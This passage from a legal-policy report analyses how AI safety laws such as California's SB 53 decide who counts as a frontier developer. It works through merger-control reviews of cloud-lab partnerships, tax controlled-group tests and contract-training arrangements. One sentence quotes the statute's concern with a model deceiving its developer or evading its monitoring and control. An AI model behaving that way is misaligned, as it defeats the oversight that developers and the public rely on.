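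American law also has a broad test, used in national-security reviews of foreign investment. Under the *Control* section of the Code of Federal Regulations, control includes the power to decide important matters through a dominant minority of votes, board seats, contracts or arrangements to act in concert, even if the investor never uses that power. A state legislature that wanted a broader test than the HSR one could use this federal test as a model.

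### Microsoft and OpenAI

The CMA's most detailed investigation of an AI partnership concerned Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft had invested over $13 billion since 2019 and was OpenAI's largest investor. It could not appoint a director to OpenAI or to the non-profit that managed it, and its voting rights mostly covered ordinary investor protections. But Microsoft had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing and held an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's intellectual property, which OpenAI could also use.

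Microsoft acknowledged that it had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019. By the time the CMA investigated, it was too late to review that change, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since acquired de facto control.

The CMA opened the case in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. During those few days, Microsoft hired Altman and offered a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to join him. The CMA read the companies' internal documents and concluded that Microsoft had influenced events but had not driven them. Microsoft learned of the dismissal less than an hour before it was announced. The board also faced separate pressure from most of OpenAI's employees, who had threatened to resign.

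Supplying computing power gave Microsoft more lasting influence over OpenAI. According to the CMA, Microsoft's control of the supply let it put significant pressure on OpenAI. In January 2025, however, Microsoft gave up some of its exclusivity in return for a right of first refusal on new capacity, and it allowed OpenAI to build more capacity with other suppliers, mainly for research and training. OpenAI had already raised $6.6 billion from several investors, and the non-profit's board had grown from four members to ten within about a year. In March 2025, the CMA decided that Microsoft had a high degree of material influence over OpenAI but could not dictate its commercial policy.

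The decision came 15 months after the case opened and relied partly on contract changes only six weeks old. A laboratory that has to know each January whether it is a large frontier developer can't wait that long, and its status might change with its next computing contract. Even the partners disagreed. Microsoft acknowledged having material influence over OpenAI, but OpenAI at first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control.

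The CMA was also examining commercial policy, such as which businesses OpenAI could work with. OpenAI decided which models to develop and what research to pursue. A finding of de facto control would not by itself have shown that Microsoft directed the training of a model.

### Amazon, Google and Anthropic

Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic in 2023 and 2024 through notes convertible into non-voting shares. It also became Anthropic's primary cloud provider and gained the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. According to the CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), these arrangements can contribute to material influence in some circumstances.

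The CMA never decided whether Amazon had influence over Anthropic. At that time it had jurisdiction only if the target's UK turnover exceeded £70 million or the two companies together accounted for at least 25 per cent of the supply of some product or service in the UK. Neither condition was met. The decision is therefore not authority for the claim that Amazon lacked influence.

Google had similar rights in relation to Anthropic, including non-voting shares, convertible notes, agreements to supply computing and distribute models, and consultation rights. In November 2024 the CMA found that these did not give Google material influence. Google had no votes or board seat, and none of the supply or funding agreements required Anthropic to get Google's consent. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights and might want different things from Anthropic. The companies' internal documents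 showed a lot of contact between them, but mostly about technical work.

Google's position differed from Microsoft's mainly in how easily the laboratory could find other partners. Anthropic bought computing from both Google and Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. The CMA noted that a non-exclusive supplier can still have material influence, so a second cloud contract makes dependence harder to prove but isn't a complete defence.

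The FTC's staff studied the same three partnerships and reported in January 2025 that the partnerships gave the cloud companies consultation, control and exclusivity rights to varying degrees. They also required the laboratories to spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud services. At least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. The staff did not decide whether any cloud company controlled a laboratory, and said it was not offering a formal legal analysis.

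Their report is still useful as a list of rights to look for in a contract. For example, the agreements may allow the partners to place engineers in each other's companies. This is especially relevant to a divided run because an investor's engineers could help train a model even if the investor had no voting shares.

The European Commission also considered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and Margrethe Vestager, then its competition commissioner, announced in June 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired control on a lasting basis. Since then, no authority appears to have found control in any of the three partnerships. The CMA's *Microsoft / OpenAI partnership merger inquiry* (2023) page lists nothing after the CMA published its decision in April 2025, although Microsoft received about 27 per cent of OpenAI's restructured business that October.

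The definition of control does not change whether OpenAI meets the revenue test in SB 53. OpenAI's 2024 revenue was about $3.5 billion, seven times the $500 million threshold, before counting any affiliate. The definition matters more for a smaller laboratory with a large backer.

### A laboratory with a 30 per cent investor

Suppose a laboratory called Gamma trains a model by itself using 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which makes it a frontier developer. Gamma is an ordinary corporation that earned $200 million last year. A cloud company with $40 billion in revenue holds 30 per cent of Gamma's votes, names one of its five directors, and can veto its budget, business plan and choice of chief executive. Fourteen funds each hold 5 per cent of the votes, attend every meeting and vote independently.

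If the cloud company is an affiliate, Gamma's revenue under SB 53 is $40.2 billion and Gamma is a large frontier developer. Otherwise, its revenue is $200 million, well below the threshold.

| Test | Is the investor an affiliate? | Revenue counted |
|---|---|---|
| HSR control | no | $0.2 billion |
| EU revenue rule, Article 5(4) | probably not | $0.2 billion |
| British de facto control | probably not | $0.2 billion |
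| Rule 405 | uncertain | $0.2 or $40.2 billion |
| EU decisive influence | yes | $40.2 billion |
| British material influence | almost certainly | $40.2 billion |

Rule 405 is the test a California court would most likely borrow, but it gives the least certain answer. The cloud company could argue that a veto lets it prevent decisions but not direct them. The state could answer that a chief executive who needs the cloud company's approval for every budget will usually propose one that the company likes. The state could also point out that the rule covers power created by contract.

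Evidence of how the cloud company used its vetoes might settle the matter. If it rejected two budgets until Gamma agreed to train a larger model, the company could hardly deny that it had caused the direction of Gamma's policies. The state would have a weaker case if the company had approved every budget without comment, although the rule requires only that the investor have the power to direct those policies.

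Small changes in the contract can alter these results. If the vetoes covered only new shares and the sale of the company, the cloud company would probably lose its decisive influence under EU law, but its 30 per cent of the votes would probably still give it material influence in Britain. If it had only non-voting shares and consultation rights, as Google did in Anthropic, it might have neither kind of influence. If Gamma were an LLC and the cloud company had a right to half its profits, the cloud company would be an affiliate under the HSR test even without any votes.

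### Certainty or reach

Gamma could apply the HSR test in an afternoon by reading its share register and the agreement on appointing directors, and a regulator could check the answer just as quickly. A material influence test would require both to judge how much Gamma depended on its supplier and how its managers responded to the investor's wishes. The CMA needed internal messages to make that judgment about OpenAI, so a state office that relied on published documents would often miss the most important evidence.

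New York's ownership filings would not fill that gap. They don't have to include a shareholder agreement that contains the cloud company's vetoes, and Gamma would have to file only if it already counted as a large frontier developer.

A broad test can also link too many companies. If material influence counted as control, two rival laboratories with the same cloud investor could be affiliates, even if they shared no staff, money or plans. A laboratory with three influential investors could have all three investors' revenue added to its own.

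Influence also doesn't necessarily give a laboratory access to the investor's money. Parent can pay for Beta's safety staff whenever it chooses. Gamma's cloud company hasn't promised to pay for Gamma's, and could veto a budget that included them. That veto is a good reason to hold the cloud company responsible for what it blocks, but not to treat Gamma as a company with $40 billion.

A 50 per cent rule with a provision against deliberate avoidance is probably the better choice for the revenue test. It would miss some investors with real power, but the laboratory would still have to file the reports that SB 53 requires of every frontier developer.

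Deciding who developed a model requires different evidence. A cloud company with 10 per cent of a laboratory's shares might have engineers at the laboratory who choose the training data, set the learning schedule and decide when to stop the run. Another company might own all of a laboratory and never interfere with its research. The HSR test would link only the full owner to its laboratory, even though the 10 per cent investor had done more to shape a model. A regulator would find that in the training records, not the share register.

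## Testing for common ownership with tax law

Tests in merger law mostly measure one company's power over another, while those in American tax law more often just count shares. The tax tests were a response to owners who split one business into several companies to get a separate tax allowance for each. A compute threshold can reward splitting a business in much the same way.

### Why owners multiplied companies

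In the early 1970s, an American company paid tax of 22 per cent on its profits and a surtax of 26 per cent on anything above $25,000. A company that earned $250,000 therefore owed $58,500 in surtax. If its owner could split the business into ten companies that earned $25,000 each, none of them would owe surtax.

Congress first tried to stop such splits by looking at motive. Before 1964, the tax authorities granted or refused the extra allowances depending on the taxpayer's reasons, as the U.S. Supreme Court explained in *United States v. Vogel Fertilizer Co.* (1982). An owner could usually offer a respectable reason, such as limiting liability. In 1964 Congress added tests based only on percentages of share ownership, and the Court noted that these had worked better.

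A motive test would probably work poorly for AI too. Most groups divide their training for commercial reasons, so a rule that required an intention to avoid the threshold would not cover them. The result of a percentage test does not depend on the group's intent.

The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) still relies on this approach. For example, a business is exempt from a limit on deducting interest if its gross receipts averaged no more than $25 million a year, adjusted for inflation, over the past three years. According to the IRS's *FAQs Regarding the Aggregation Rules Under Section 448(c)(2)*, related companies must add their receipts together so that a large business can't pass the test by dividing itself into small ones.

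Read literally, California's SB 53 adds together affiliates' revenue but not their computing, so the two laboratories in Parent's group each get an allowance of 10^26 operations.

### Parents and subsidiaries

In tax law, a controlled group is a set of companies that are counted together. Under section 1563 of the Internal Revenue Code (*Definitions and special rules*), a parent and a subsidiary form a controlled group if the parent owns at least 80 per cent of the subsidiary's votes or of the value of its shares.

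The rule tests each link in a chain of ownership separately, much as merger lawyers do to find the ultimate parent entity. If P owns 80 per cent of T, and T owns 80 per cent of X, all three belong to the group.

Section 1563 also ignores some shares that a parent might give to people likely to side with it. Suppose Parent owned 70 per cent of Beta, outside investors owned 15 per cent, and Beta's employees owned 15 per cent under terms that favoured Parent and substantially restricted their right to sell. The employees' shares would not count, so Parent would own 70 of the remaining 85 parts, or 82 per cent, and the companies would form a group. AI companies often pay their staff partly in shares, so an 80 per cent rule without this correction would be easy to avoid.

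Other parts of the tax code use the same definition, and some change the percentages. Section 414 uses it for pensions. Section 52 uses it for employment credits but replaces "at least 80 percent" with "more than 50 percent" for parents and subsidiaries. Section 41(f) makes the same change for the research credit, which also has its own rules on contract research.

| Provision | Purpose | Parent and subsidiary | Companies with the same few human owners |
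|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1563 itself | sharing certain tax allowances | at least 80% | more than 50% identical ownership |
| Section 414(b) and (c) | pensions | at least 80% | at least 80% in total, and more than 50% identical |
| Section 52 | employment credits, and the gross receipts test | more than 50% | at least 80% in total, and more than 50% identical |
| Section 41(f) | research credit | more than 50% | at least 80% in total, and more than 50% identical |

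The lower 50 per cent threshold in sections 52 and 41(f) applies only to parents and subsidiaries, so a summary that gives 50 per cent for credits and 80 per cent for pensions is wrong about half of the test.

### Companies with the same human owners

The last column of the table covers what tax lawyers call a brother-sister group, in which five or fewer individuals, estates or trusts own each company. Most people would call Alpha and Beta sister companies, but tax law puts them in a parent-subsidiary group because another company owns them both.

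The test for pensions and credits has two parts. The owners must together hold at least 80 per cent of each company. Their identical ownership, which is the sum of each owner's smallest stake in any of the companies, must also be more than 50 per cent.

Suppose two people, X and Y, owned Alpha and Beta directly:

| Owner | Alpha | Beta | Identical ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 40% | 40% |
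| Y | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 80% |

X and Y together own all of both companies, which meets the 80 per cent test. Their identical ownership is 80 per cent, which meets the more-than-50 per cent test, so the companies form a group.

If X owned all of Alpha and half of Beta, and a stranger owned the rest of Beta, the companies would not form a group. X's identical ownership would be exactly 50 per cent, and the rule requires more than that. X would also own less than the 80 per cent of Beta required for pensions and credits. If X bought one more share of Beta, the companies would be a group under section 1563's own rule, but still not for pensions or credits.

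The limit of five owners also has odd effects. If seven founders owned equal shares of both companies, any five of them would hold 71 per cent of each. That is below the 80 per cent threshold, so the companies would not form a group for pensions or credits, even though the same people owned both. With six equal founders, any five would hold 83 per cent, and the companies would form a group.

These rules suit family businesses, where a few people own everything. A large AI laboratory usually has many more owners, including funds and other companies, so the brother-sister test would seldom apply. It would be more useful where a founder personally owns several young companies.

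### Fertilizer and popcorn

The Vogel case shows that a small stake can matter a great deal. Arthur Vogel owned 77.49 per cent of a fertilizer company in Iowa, and Richard Crain owned the other 22.51 per cent. Vogel also held 87.5 per cent of the votes in a popcorn company and more than 90 per cent of its value, while Crain owned no part of that company.

Vogel's identical ownership was 77.49 per cent, well over half. The parties disputed whether Crain's shares in the fertilizer company counted towards the required 80 per cent. A Treasury regulation counted them, because it let the five or fewer owners satisfy the test "singly or in combination". The Supreme Court struck down that part of the regulation, holding that a person's shares count only if the person owns some of every company in the group. Without Crain's shares, the fertilizer company was 2.51 percentage points short, so each company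 could have its own allowance.

The government objected that, on this reading, the two companies would have become a group if Crain had bought a single share of the popcorn company. The Court replied that every mechanical test has a sharp line somewhere, and that nobody would buy a share in order to pay more tax. It also thought that requiring each owner to hold stock in both companies gave owners fair warning, since someone who holds even one share of the second company knows that the company exists.

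That last point is somewhat persuasive for AI, because an investor who owns part of Beta and nothing of Alpha may have no way to learn how much computing Alpha has used. But the rule is also very easy to get around, because the investor only has to avoid buying a stake in Alpha.

Justice Blackmun dissented, joined by Justice White. He considered the statute ambiguous and would have deferred to the tax authorities, since the 50 per cent part of the test already measured how much the two companies' ownership overlapped. The majority gave the regulation less weight because the Treasury had issued it under a general power to make rules, not a specific power to define the term. New York's new AI office could face the same objection if it widened the definition of a developer under its power to implement the RAISE Act, although a decision about federal tax would not bind New York's courts.

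According to Tax Notes, the Treasury changed its regulations on credits and pensions to follow the decision. In 2004 Congress dropped the 80 per cent requirement from section 1563's test, but kept it for other laws that use the definition. The fertilizer and popcorn companies would therefore count as a group today for the allowances in section 1563's part of the code, but still not for pensions.

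### Options, companies and relatives

An owner could try to stay below a percentage threshold by giving some shares to a spouse or holding them through a partnership. Section 1563 deals with this through attribution, which treats one person's shares as another's.

The tax rule, unlike the American merger-notification rules, treats someone with an option to buy shares as already owning them. If SpaceX's option to buy Cursor covered the shares themselves, the tax rule would have treated SpaceX as Cursor's owner when Grok 4.5 came out in July 2026, even though the purchase had not yet closed.

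Under Section 1563, a group dividing an allowance generally leaves out a new member that belonged to it for less than half of the year's days before December 31. Cursor joined about 140 days before that date, so it would be left out for 2026 if membership began with the purchase, but included if it began with the option in April. A rule like this is reasonable for an annual allowance but would work poorly for training compute, since a company can do a great deal of training in 140 days.

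When a company or partnership holds shares, some of them count as belonging to its owners. In the brother-sister test, anyone with at least 5 per cent of a company by value counts as owning the same percentage of the shares the company holds. A founder with 40 per cent of Parent would count as owning 40 per cent of both Alpha and Beta. If Parent sold half of Beta, the founder's attributed stake in Beta would fall to 20 per cent.

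The family rules apply only to the brother-sister test. A person generally counts as owning a spouse's shares, unless the two keep their businesses thoroughly separate. Parents and children under 21 count as owning each other's shares. A person counts as owning the shares of adult children, grandchildren, parents and grandparents only if that person already owns more than half of the company. Brothers and sisters do not count as owning each other's shares.

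These rules could link businesses that had nothing to do with each other. For example, a woman might own one company and her husband another, with neither taking part in the other's business. The exception for spouses kept the companies from being grouped until the couple had a child, who then counted as owning both. Congress has since provided, in the current text of U.S. Code section 414, that this alone does not generally create a group for pension purposes.

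An AI law would need attribution rules for options and holding companies more than for relatives. It would also have to distinguish attributing shares from attributing conduct, because a person who counts as the owner of a spouse's laboratory may not have trained anything.

### The doctors who owned exactly half

A pension plan gets favourable tax treatment only if it doesn't discriminate in favour of highly paid staff. An owner might try to satisfy this rule by employing the managers in one company, with a generous plan, and everyone else in another company without one. Section 414 prevents this by treating all employees of a controlled group as working for a single employer. Some doctors found that they could avoid this treatment by owning exactly half of the business that employed their staff.

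The U.S. Tax Court's *Kiddie v. Commissioner* (1978) concerned Thomas Kiddie, a pathologist whose medical corporation provided a hospital's pathology service. In 1972 his corporation and a colleague's formed a partnership, each owning half, which took over the hospital work that year. The tax authorities argued that the pension plan of Kiddie's corporation should take account of the partnership's staff. The court disagreed, because owning half of the partnership did not give Kiddie's corporation control of it.

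The U.S. Tax Court case *Garland v. Commissioner* (1979) involved Lloyd Garland, a neurosurgeon in Lubbock, Texas, who had practised in partnership with another doctor, Jack Dunn. On February 1, 1973, they dissolved the partnership, and on the same day Dunn formed a new one with a professional association that Garland wholly owned. The association had a right to half of the new partnership's profits. The two doctors still worked together, but Garland's pension now came from the association, and he was its only employee.

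Judge Dawson held that the association's plan could leave out the partnership's employees. He reasoned that the ownership tests in section 414 were the only way to decide whether to combine affiliated employers, so the tax authorities could not rely instead on a general objection to discrimination. Garland could rely on the test because it was precise. An AI law based only on a fixed ownership percentage would give a group the same assurance that a subsidiary just below that percentage would not be combined with it.

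### Linking firms by the work they do

In December 1980, Congress passed *Public Law 96-613*, which added section 414(m) to the tax code under a heading about preventing abuse "through the use of separate corporations or other organizations". *Controlled and affiliated service groups*, a chapter from IRS training material, explains that the ownership tests had failed to cover many avoidance arrangements.

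The new section created the affiliated service group. It starts from a service organisation, which is a firm whose main business is performing services. According to the current text in the U.S. Code, another firm joins the group in any of these ways:

- it is a service organisation that owns part of the first firm and regularly works for it, or regularly works alongside it for customers
- a significant part of its business is doing work for the group that employees in that field have historically done, and highly paid employees of the group own at least 10 per cent of it
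- its main business is managing the first firm on a regular and continuing basis, whether or not it owns any shares.

The first route would include Garland's association, because it was a partner in the practice and regularly worked with it. That route sets no minimum stake, so cutting the association's share from 50 per cent to 5 would not have kept it out.

The second route would apply if senior engineers at a laboratory owned 12 per cent of a firm that did much of the laboratory's work for a fee. The third requires no common ownership. Section 414 also treats borrowed staff as employees of the company that borrows them if they work there substantially full time for at least a year under its primary direction or control. Under such a rule, Alpha's engineers could count as Beta's staff even while Alpha paid their salaries.

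This approach has drawbacks. To apply the terms "regularly" and "significant", someone must examine the facts of each relationship, which is slower than reading a share register. The Tax Adviser warned in 2016 that companies often overlook affiliated service groups. The Treasury proposed regulations in the 1980s but has never finished them, and the IRS still described the subject as under review in its FAQs.

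The wording is also dated. Under the proposed regulations, work counts as historically done by employees if it was not unusual for employees to do it on December 13, 1980, when nobody was running reinforcement learning on language models. A laboratory that spends most of its money on chips also might not count as a service organisation.

An AI law that copied the rule without these limits would also cover too many companies. If it linked a company to any shareholder that regularly provides services, it would link Anthropic to Google, although Britain's merger regulator found that Google had no material influence over Anthropic. It would also add $40 billion to Gamma's revenue even if Gamma's cloud supplier held only one share.

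A narrower version could cover only firms that regularly did part of the training of the same model. That would leave out most cloud suppliers and investors, but the regulator would need training records of a sort that an ownership test doesn't require.

### A 50 per cent line in export control

A recent American rule relies on ownership alone, with no test of control or work. Exporters need a licence to send certain goods and technology to foreign organisations on the Commerce Department's Entity List. Until 2025, these restrictions did not cover a separate subsidiary of a listed company unless the department had listed it too.

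The Affiliates Rule changed this when it took effect on September 29, 2025, according to the Federal Register's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), which wrote the rule, says the restrictions automatically extend to any entity in which listed companies directly or indirectly own at least 50 per cent.

The rule adds together the stakes of different listed owners. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains that a foreign company is covered if one listed company owns 30 per cent and another owns 20, and nobody has to show that the two cooperate. But a foreign company whose only listed owner holds 49 per cent is not covered, even if that owner controls its board. American entities are exempt, whoever owns them.

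The rule was in force for about six weeks. After a trade agreement with China, the Bureau of Industry and Security suspended it for a year, until November 9, 2026. On that day, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the bureau extended the suspension through January 10, 2027, without changing the rule itself. The restrictions will return after that unless the bureau acts again.

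Even if it were in force, a rule of this design would not solve the running case. It adds up owners' stakes to pass an existing restriction down to the companies they own, but it doesn't add up what the companies have done. On the literal reading of SB 53, neither Parent nor Alpha is a frontier developer, so neither has a status to pass to Beta. The rule also passes restrictions only from owners to the companies they own, so a listed company's parent and sister companies are not covered merely because it is on the list.

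An ownership test creates work for other businesses. Once the export ownership rule applies, exporters will have to find out who owns a customer, including through intermediate companies, as well as check the customer's name against a list. A cloud provider would face similar work if an AI law made it check whether a customer belonged to a group that was already training a large model.

### When an outsider owns half of Beta

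In the original running case, the three companies form a group under every ownership test. Suppose instead that Parent keeps all of Alpha but sells part of Beta to an unrelated investor, and each company does the same training as before. For each test, the table shows the figures, in units of 10^26, that a regulator would compare with the threshold if an AI law added together the computing done by companies in the same group.

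| Parent's share of Beta | At least 80% (pensions) | More than 50% (credits) | At least 50% (merger notification) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 50% | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 1.4 |
| 49% | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0.9 and 0.5 |

Equal shares are a natural arrangement for two partners, so the choice between "more than 50 per cent" and "at least 50 per cent" could decide many cases. An "at least 50 per cent" test would have stopped Kiddie and Garland, though their lawyers might then have tried a 49 per cent share.

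A test based on how companies work together could still link Alpha and Beta at 50 per cent. Alpha owns no shares in Beta, but the pension rules on affiliated service groups attribute ownership more broadly, so a company can count as owning its majority shareholder's shares. Alpha would therefore count as a shareholder in Beta through Parent. If both were service organisations and Alpha regularly trained models for Beta to finish, they would belong to one group.

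The word "regularly" is the weak point in this test when it is applied to AI. Doctors treat patients together every week, whereas Alpha might hand over one checkpoint and never work with Beta again. That model could still be the most powerful in the world. A work-based test for AI would have to cover a single large project as well as a continuing relationship.

### Adding computing the way tax law adds receipts

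California could amend SB 53 to add the computing of a developer's controlled group to the developer's own, as the interest rule does with gross receipts. Alpha and Beta would then each have a figure of 1.4. As with a rule modelled on merger notification, the state would not have to prove a common plan.

The change would matter most if no such plan existed and Beta's managers thought of the second stage later. The present law probably doesn't cover that case. Under a group rule, Beta would be a developer because it trained the finished model and its group used enough computing. Alpha could reasonably argue that it never set out to train a model of that size.

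Tax law counts all of a group member's receipts, not just the parent's share. The same method would count all of Beta's computing even if Parent owned only 51 per cent of Beta. That makes sense for a threshold meant to track the model's abilities, since having outside shareholders doesn't reduce those abilities.

Receipts can be added together because they are all dollars, but training operations should be added only when they went into the same model. A group that trained three unrelated models, each with 0.4 times the threshold, would total 1.2 times the threshold even though no model crossed it. SB 53 avoids this mistake because a company can be a frontier developer only if a single model crosses 10^26 operations. A law that applied its threshold directly to companies would need a separate rule to prevent it.

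A group rule could also produce more than one developer for the same model. Section 52 handles a similar problem by dividing a credit among a group's members in proportion to the wages each paid. Alpha did 64 per cent of the computing and Beta did 36, but they can't divide a safety framework or an incident report that way. The group would have to choose one company to file for all its members, unless the law specified which one.

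Adding up computing across companies with common owners would still not cover two unrelated laboratories. If Alpha and Beta had no shareholders in common, their computing totals would stay separate, at 0.9 and 0.5, even if they had contracted to build the model together. A regulator would have to rely on the contract and the work done, or on a phrase such as New York's "group of persons acting in concert".

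## Deciding who developed a model trained under contract

When a company hires an unrelated firm to train its model, tests of control and ownership can't identify the developer. The state laws still place duties on whoever "trained" the model or "initiated" its training. To apply those words, a regulator has to read the contract and find out how the firms carried it out.

### Four contracts

A customer that rents chips runs its own training software on someone else's machines. Its engineers choose the model and the data, and it pays for the computing time even if the model is useless. The provider stores the weights on its disks, but normally only the customer has the right to access them.

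In a managed training service, the customer uploads data, picks a starting model and a few settings, and leaves the rest to the provider's software. The provider has chosen the architecture and most of the training method. The customer usually pays by the amount of text processed, regardless of the quality of the result. Most of these services fine-tune existing models, so it would be unusual for one to take a model past 10^26 operations.

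A customer can also hire a firm to train a model to a specification, which might set the model's size, target test scores and delivery date, and leave the contractor to decide how to meet them. The price clause determines who pays for a failure. A guide from the State of Indiana describes the usual forms: a lump sum for a deliverable, payment for time and materials, or the contractor's actual costs plus a profit. The contractor normally pays for any overrun under a lump sum, but under the other two forms the customer pays for the work whether or not it succeeds.

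The buyer of a finished checkpoint becomes involved only after training ends. The seller chose the design, took the financial risk and was the only one of the two who could have stopped the training.

| Contract | Who chooses the design | Who bears the cost of failure | Who holds the weights | Who can stop the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip rental | customer | customer | customer, on the provider's disks | customer; provider by cutting off service |
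| Managed service | mostly the provider | usually the customer | provider, or both | both |
| Training to a specification | customer sets the goal, contractor the method | depends on the price clause | contractor until delivery, then as agreed | contractor; customer by ending the contract |
| Finished checkpoint | seller | seller | buyer, and often the seller too | seller |

These terms are typical, but real contracts often mix them. A cloud company that rents out chips may also lend engineers to tune the customer's training run, which makes the rental more like a managed service.

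### Whether the owner of the machines has "trained" the model

California's definitions, in Counsel Stack's copy, do not include one for the verb "train". The party that trains a model could therefore be whoever owns the machines, whoever operates the training run or whoever directs it.

| Reading of "trained" | Chip rental | Managed service | Training to a specification | Finished checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
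| Owned the machines | provider | provider | contractor or its cloud supplier | seller or its cloud supplier |
| Operated the run | customer | provider | contractor | seller |
| Directed the run | customer | customer, provider or both | customer, contractor or both | seller |

The ownership reading would make a cloud company the developer of every frontier model that its customers trained, including models it had no right to access. It also fits badly with the rest of SB 53. The act's catastrophic risks include a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", and its critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's monitoring. Both definitions imply that the developer monitors and controls the model, which a company that only rents out chips does not do.

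The operating reading is closest to ordinary English, in which whoever runs the training job has trained the model. It gives sensible results for chip rentals and finished checkpoints. For a managed service, it makes the provider the developer, since the provider's staff run the training software they wrote and may be the only people who can inspect the process. This is defensible for a very large run, although the provider may know little about why the customer wants the model.

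Reading "developer" as whoever operates the training run works poorly when a customer hires several contractors, because each operates only part of the run and can stay below 10^26 operations. Reading it as whoever directs the run avoids this problem but requires evidence of who made the decisions. In a commissioned run, the customer and the contractor may each have made some of them.

A court could read "trained" to cover the firm that operated the training run and "initiated" to cover the firm that ordered it.

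### Customers who never touch the machines

A customer with no chips or engineers can initiate a training run by signing a contract for a run of a stated size starting on a stated date, in the same sense that a city initiates the building of a bridge by awarding the contract. On a narrower reading, only the person who starts the software initiates training.

The two readings give the same result for three of the contracts. Under both, a customer that rents chips or submits a job to a managed service initiates the training run, and the buyer of a finished checkpoint does not. The readings differ only for training to a specification, where the narrow reading covers just the contractor and the broad reading also covers the customer.

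The broad reading needs a limit, or it could cover a bank that pays in advance for two years' access to a laboratory's next model. The payment helps to finance the training and may even be the reason it goes ahead, but the bank has ordered access to a product rather than a training run. A reasonable limit would be to count a customer as a developer only if it ordered a particular model and set or approved the scale of its training.

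California also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" enough computing. A compute budget in the contract would make the intention easy to prove. If the contract specifies only test scores, the customer might claim not to have known how many operations the work would take. That claim becomes less plausible as the price rises. At the rental price Heim assumed and 40 per cent utilisation, 10^26 operations cost about $125 million, so a customer paying $200 million for a training run should ask how many operations it will take.

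If the contractor is a frontier developer under SB 53, delivering a model that needs no further development looks like deployment, and the contractor would have to publish a transparency report that day. The contractor could reply that delivery isn't deployment because the customer, who ordered and owns the model, is not a third party. The parties should state in the contract which firm will publish the report, because the customer may otherwise assume that the contractor has done it.

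The New York and Illinois laws use the same two verbs, so they leave the same choice open. EU law avoids much of the difficulty by treating a company as the provider if it has a model developed and releases it under its own name.

### Who pays if the research fails

In 1981, the US Congress created a tax credit for companies that increase their research spending. When a company hires a contractor to do research, the Treasury's rules for the credit treat the work as the company's or the contractor's depending on who pays if it fails and who may use the results.

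The customer's side of the rule is Treasury Regulation 1.41-2(e). Under the 1989 text in the IRS's *Qualified research expenses*, a customer can generally count 65 per cent of what it pays a contractor for research, if:

- the two signed the agreement before the contractor did the work
- the customer has a right to the results, though not necessarily an exclusive one
- the customer must pay even if the research fails.

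A payment that depends on success buys a result, not research, so the customer can't count it.

Under Regulation 1.41-4A(d), a contractor can't claim the credit for research that someone else has "funded". Indiana's guide still relies on this regulation, although its title in the eCFR is *Qualified research for taxable years beginning before January 1, 1986*. Payments that depend on the research succeeding don't count as funding. If the contractor keeps no substantial rights in the results, however, the research counts as fully funded. Experience gained on the job is not a substantial right, and neither is a right that the contractor has to pay to use.

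If the customer has a right to the results, the two rules combine as follows:

| When the customer must pay | Can the contractor use the results? | Who can claim the credit |
|---|---|---|
| whatever the outcome | no | customer |
| whatever the outcome | yes | customer, and the contractor for spending beyond the fee |
| only on success | yes | contractor |
| only on success | no | nobody |

In an example in the regulation, a contractor receives $120 regardless of the outcome, has $126 of eligible expenses and keeps the right to use the results, so it can claim the remaining $6. Tax Notes reproduces a Treasury explanation confirming that the last row of the table is correct, although it looks like a mistake.

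The leading case on risk is *Fairchild Industries v. United States* (1995), decided by the Federal Circuit, an appeals court that reviews many tax refund claims. In 1982 Fairchild agreed to design a training aircraft for the Air Force. The ceiling price for the development phase later reached $133 million, but Fairchild spent $216 million on that phase before Congress cancelled the programme. The Air Force paid regular advances, which Fairchild could keep only for items the Air Force accepted.

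A lower court held that Fairchild had been spending the government's money and had expected to succeed. The Federal Circuit reversed because the test was who would bear the costs "upon failure", regardless of how likely failure was or who supplied the cash along the way. It also refused to reassess the risk with hindsight, since companies need to know, when they commit money, whether they will get the credit.

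Warranties and price caps do not necessarily give the contractor enough risk. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Capped Cost-Plus Contracts Amounted to Funded Research, Research Credit Denied* describes a 2015 appeal ruling that applied *Fairchild* to contracts that reimbursed costs up to a limit and held that the customer had funded the work. In a case that Moss Adams summarises, the engineering firm Dynetics had to redo faulty work without profit. The court still found that Dynetics bore no financial risk, reasoning that faulty work was a failure to meet the contract's terms, not a failure of the research.

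*Lockheed Martin Corp. v. U.S.* (Federal Circuit, 2000) concerned Lockheed Martin's rights to its work on rockets and targeting systems it had developed for the government. The government could use the technical data freely and show it to others, and it argued that this left the company's own rights with no practical value. The court disagreed, holding that a right to use the results in one's own business without paying is substantial even if others have it too. The court looked only at the contracts and disregarded secrecy rules and export controls.

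### What the credit tests would mean for training

The risk test gives sensible answers for three of the four contracts. It identifies the developer as the customer in a chip rental or a managed service, and as the seller in the sale of a finished checkpoint. The requirement to sign before work begins also distinguishes a customer that commissions a model from one that buys an existing model. For training to a specification, the answer depends on the price clause, and a regulator would have to check whether any advances are refundable.

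The rights test is less useful because a finished model can have many licensees, and under *Lockheed Martin* each could have a substantial right to use the model even if it had no role in training it.

The tax-credit tests would also work differently under AI law because the incentives are reversed. Both sides of a research contract want the credit, so each has a reason to accept some risk or keep some rights. Both sides of a training contract may prefer not to be the developer. They could agree that the customer pays only if the model passes its evaluations and that the contractor keeps no rights, terms under which neither side would get the tax credit. While losing a tax credit hurts only the two companies, the public would have no safety framework or incident reports if neither company counted as the developer.

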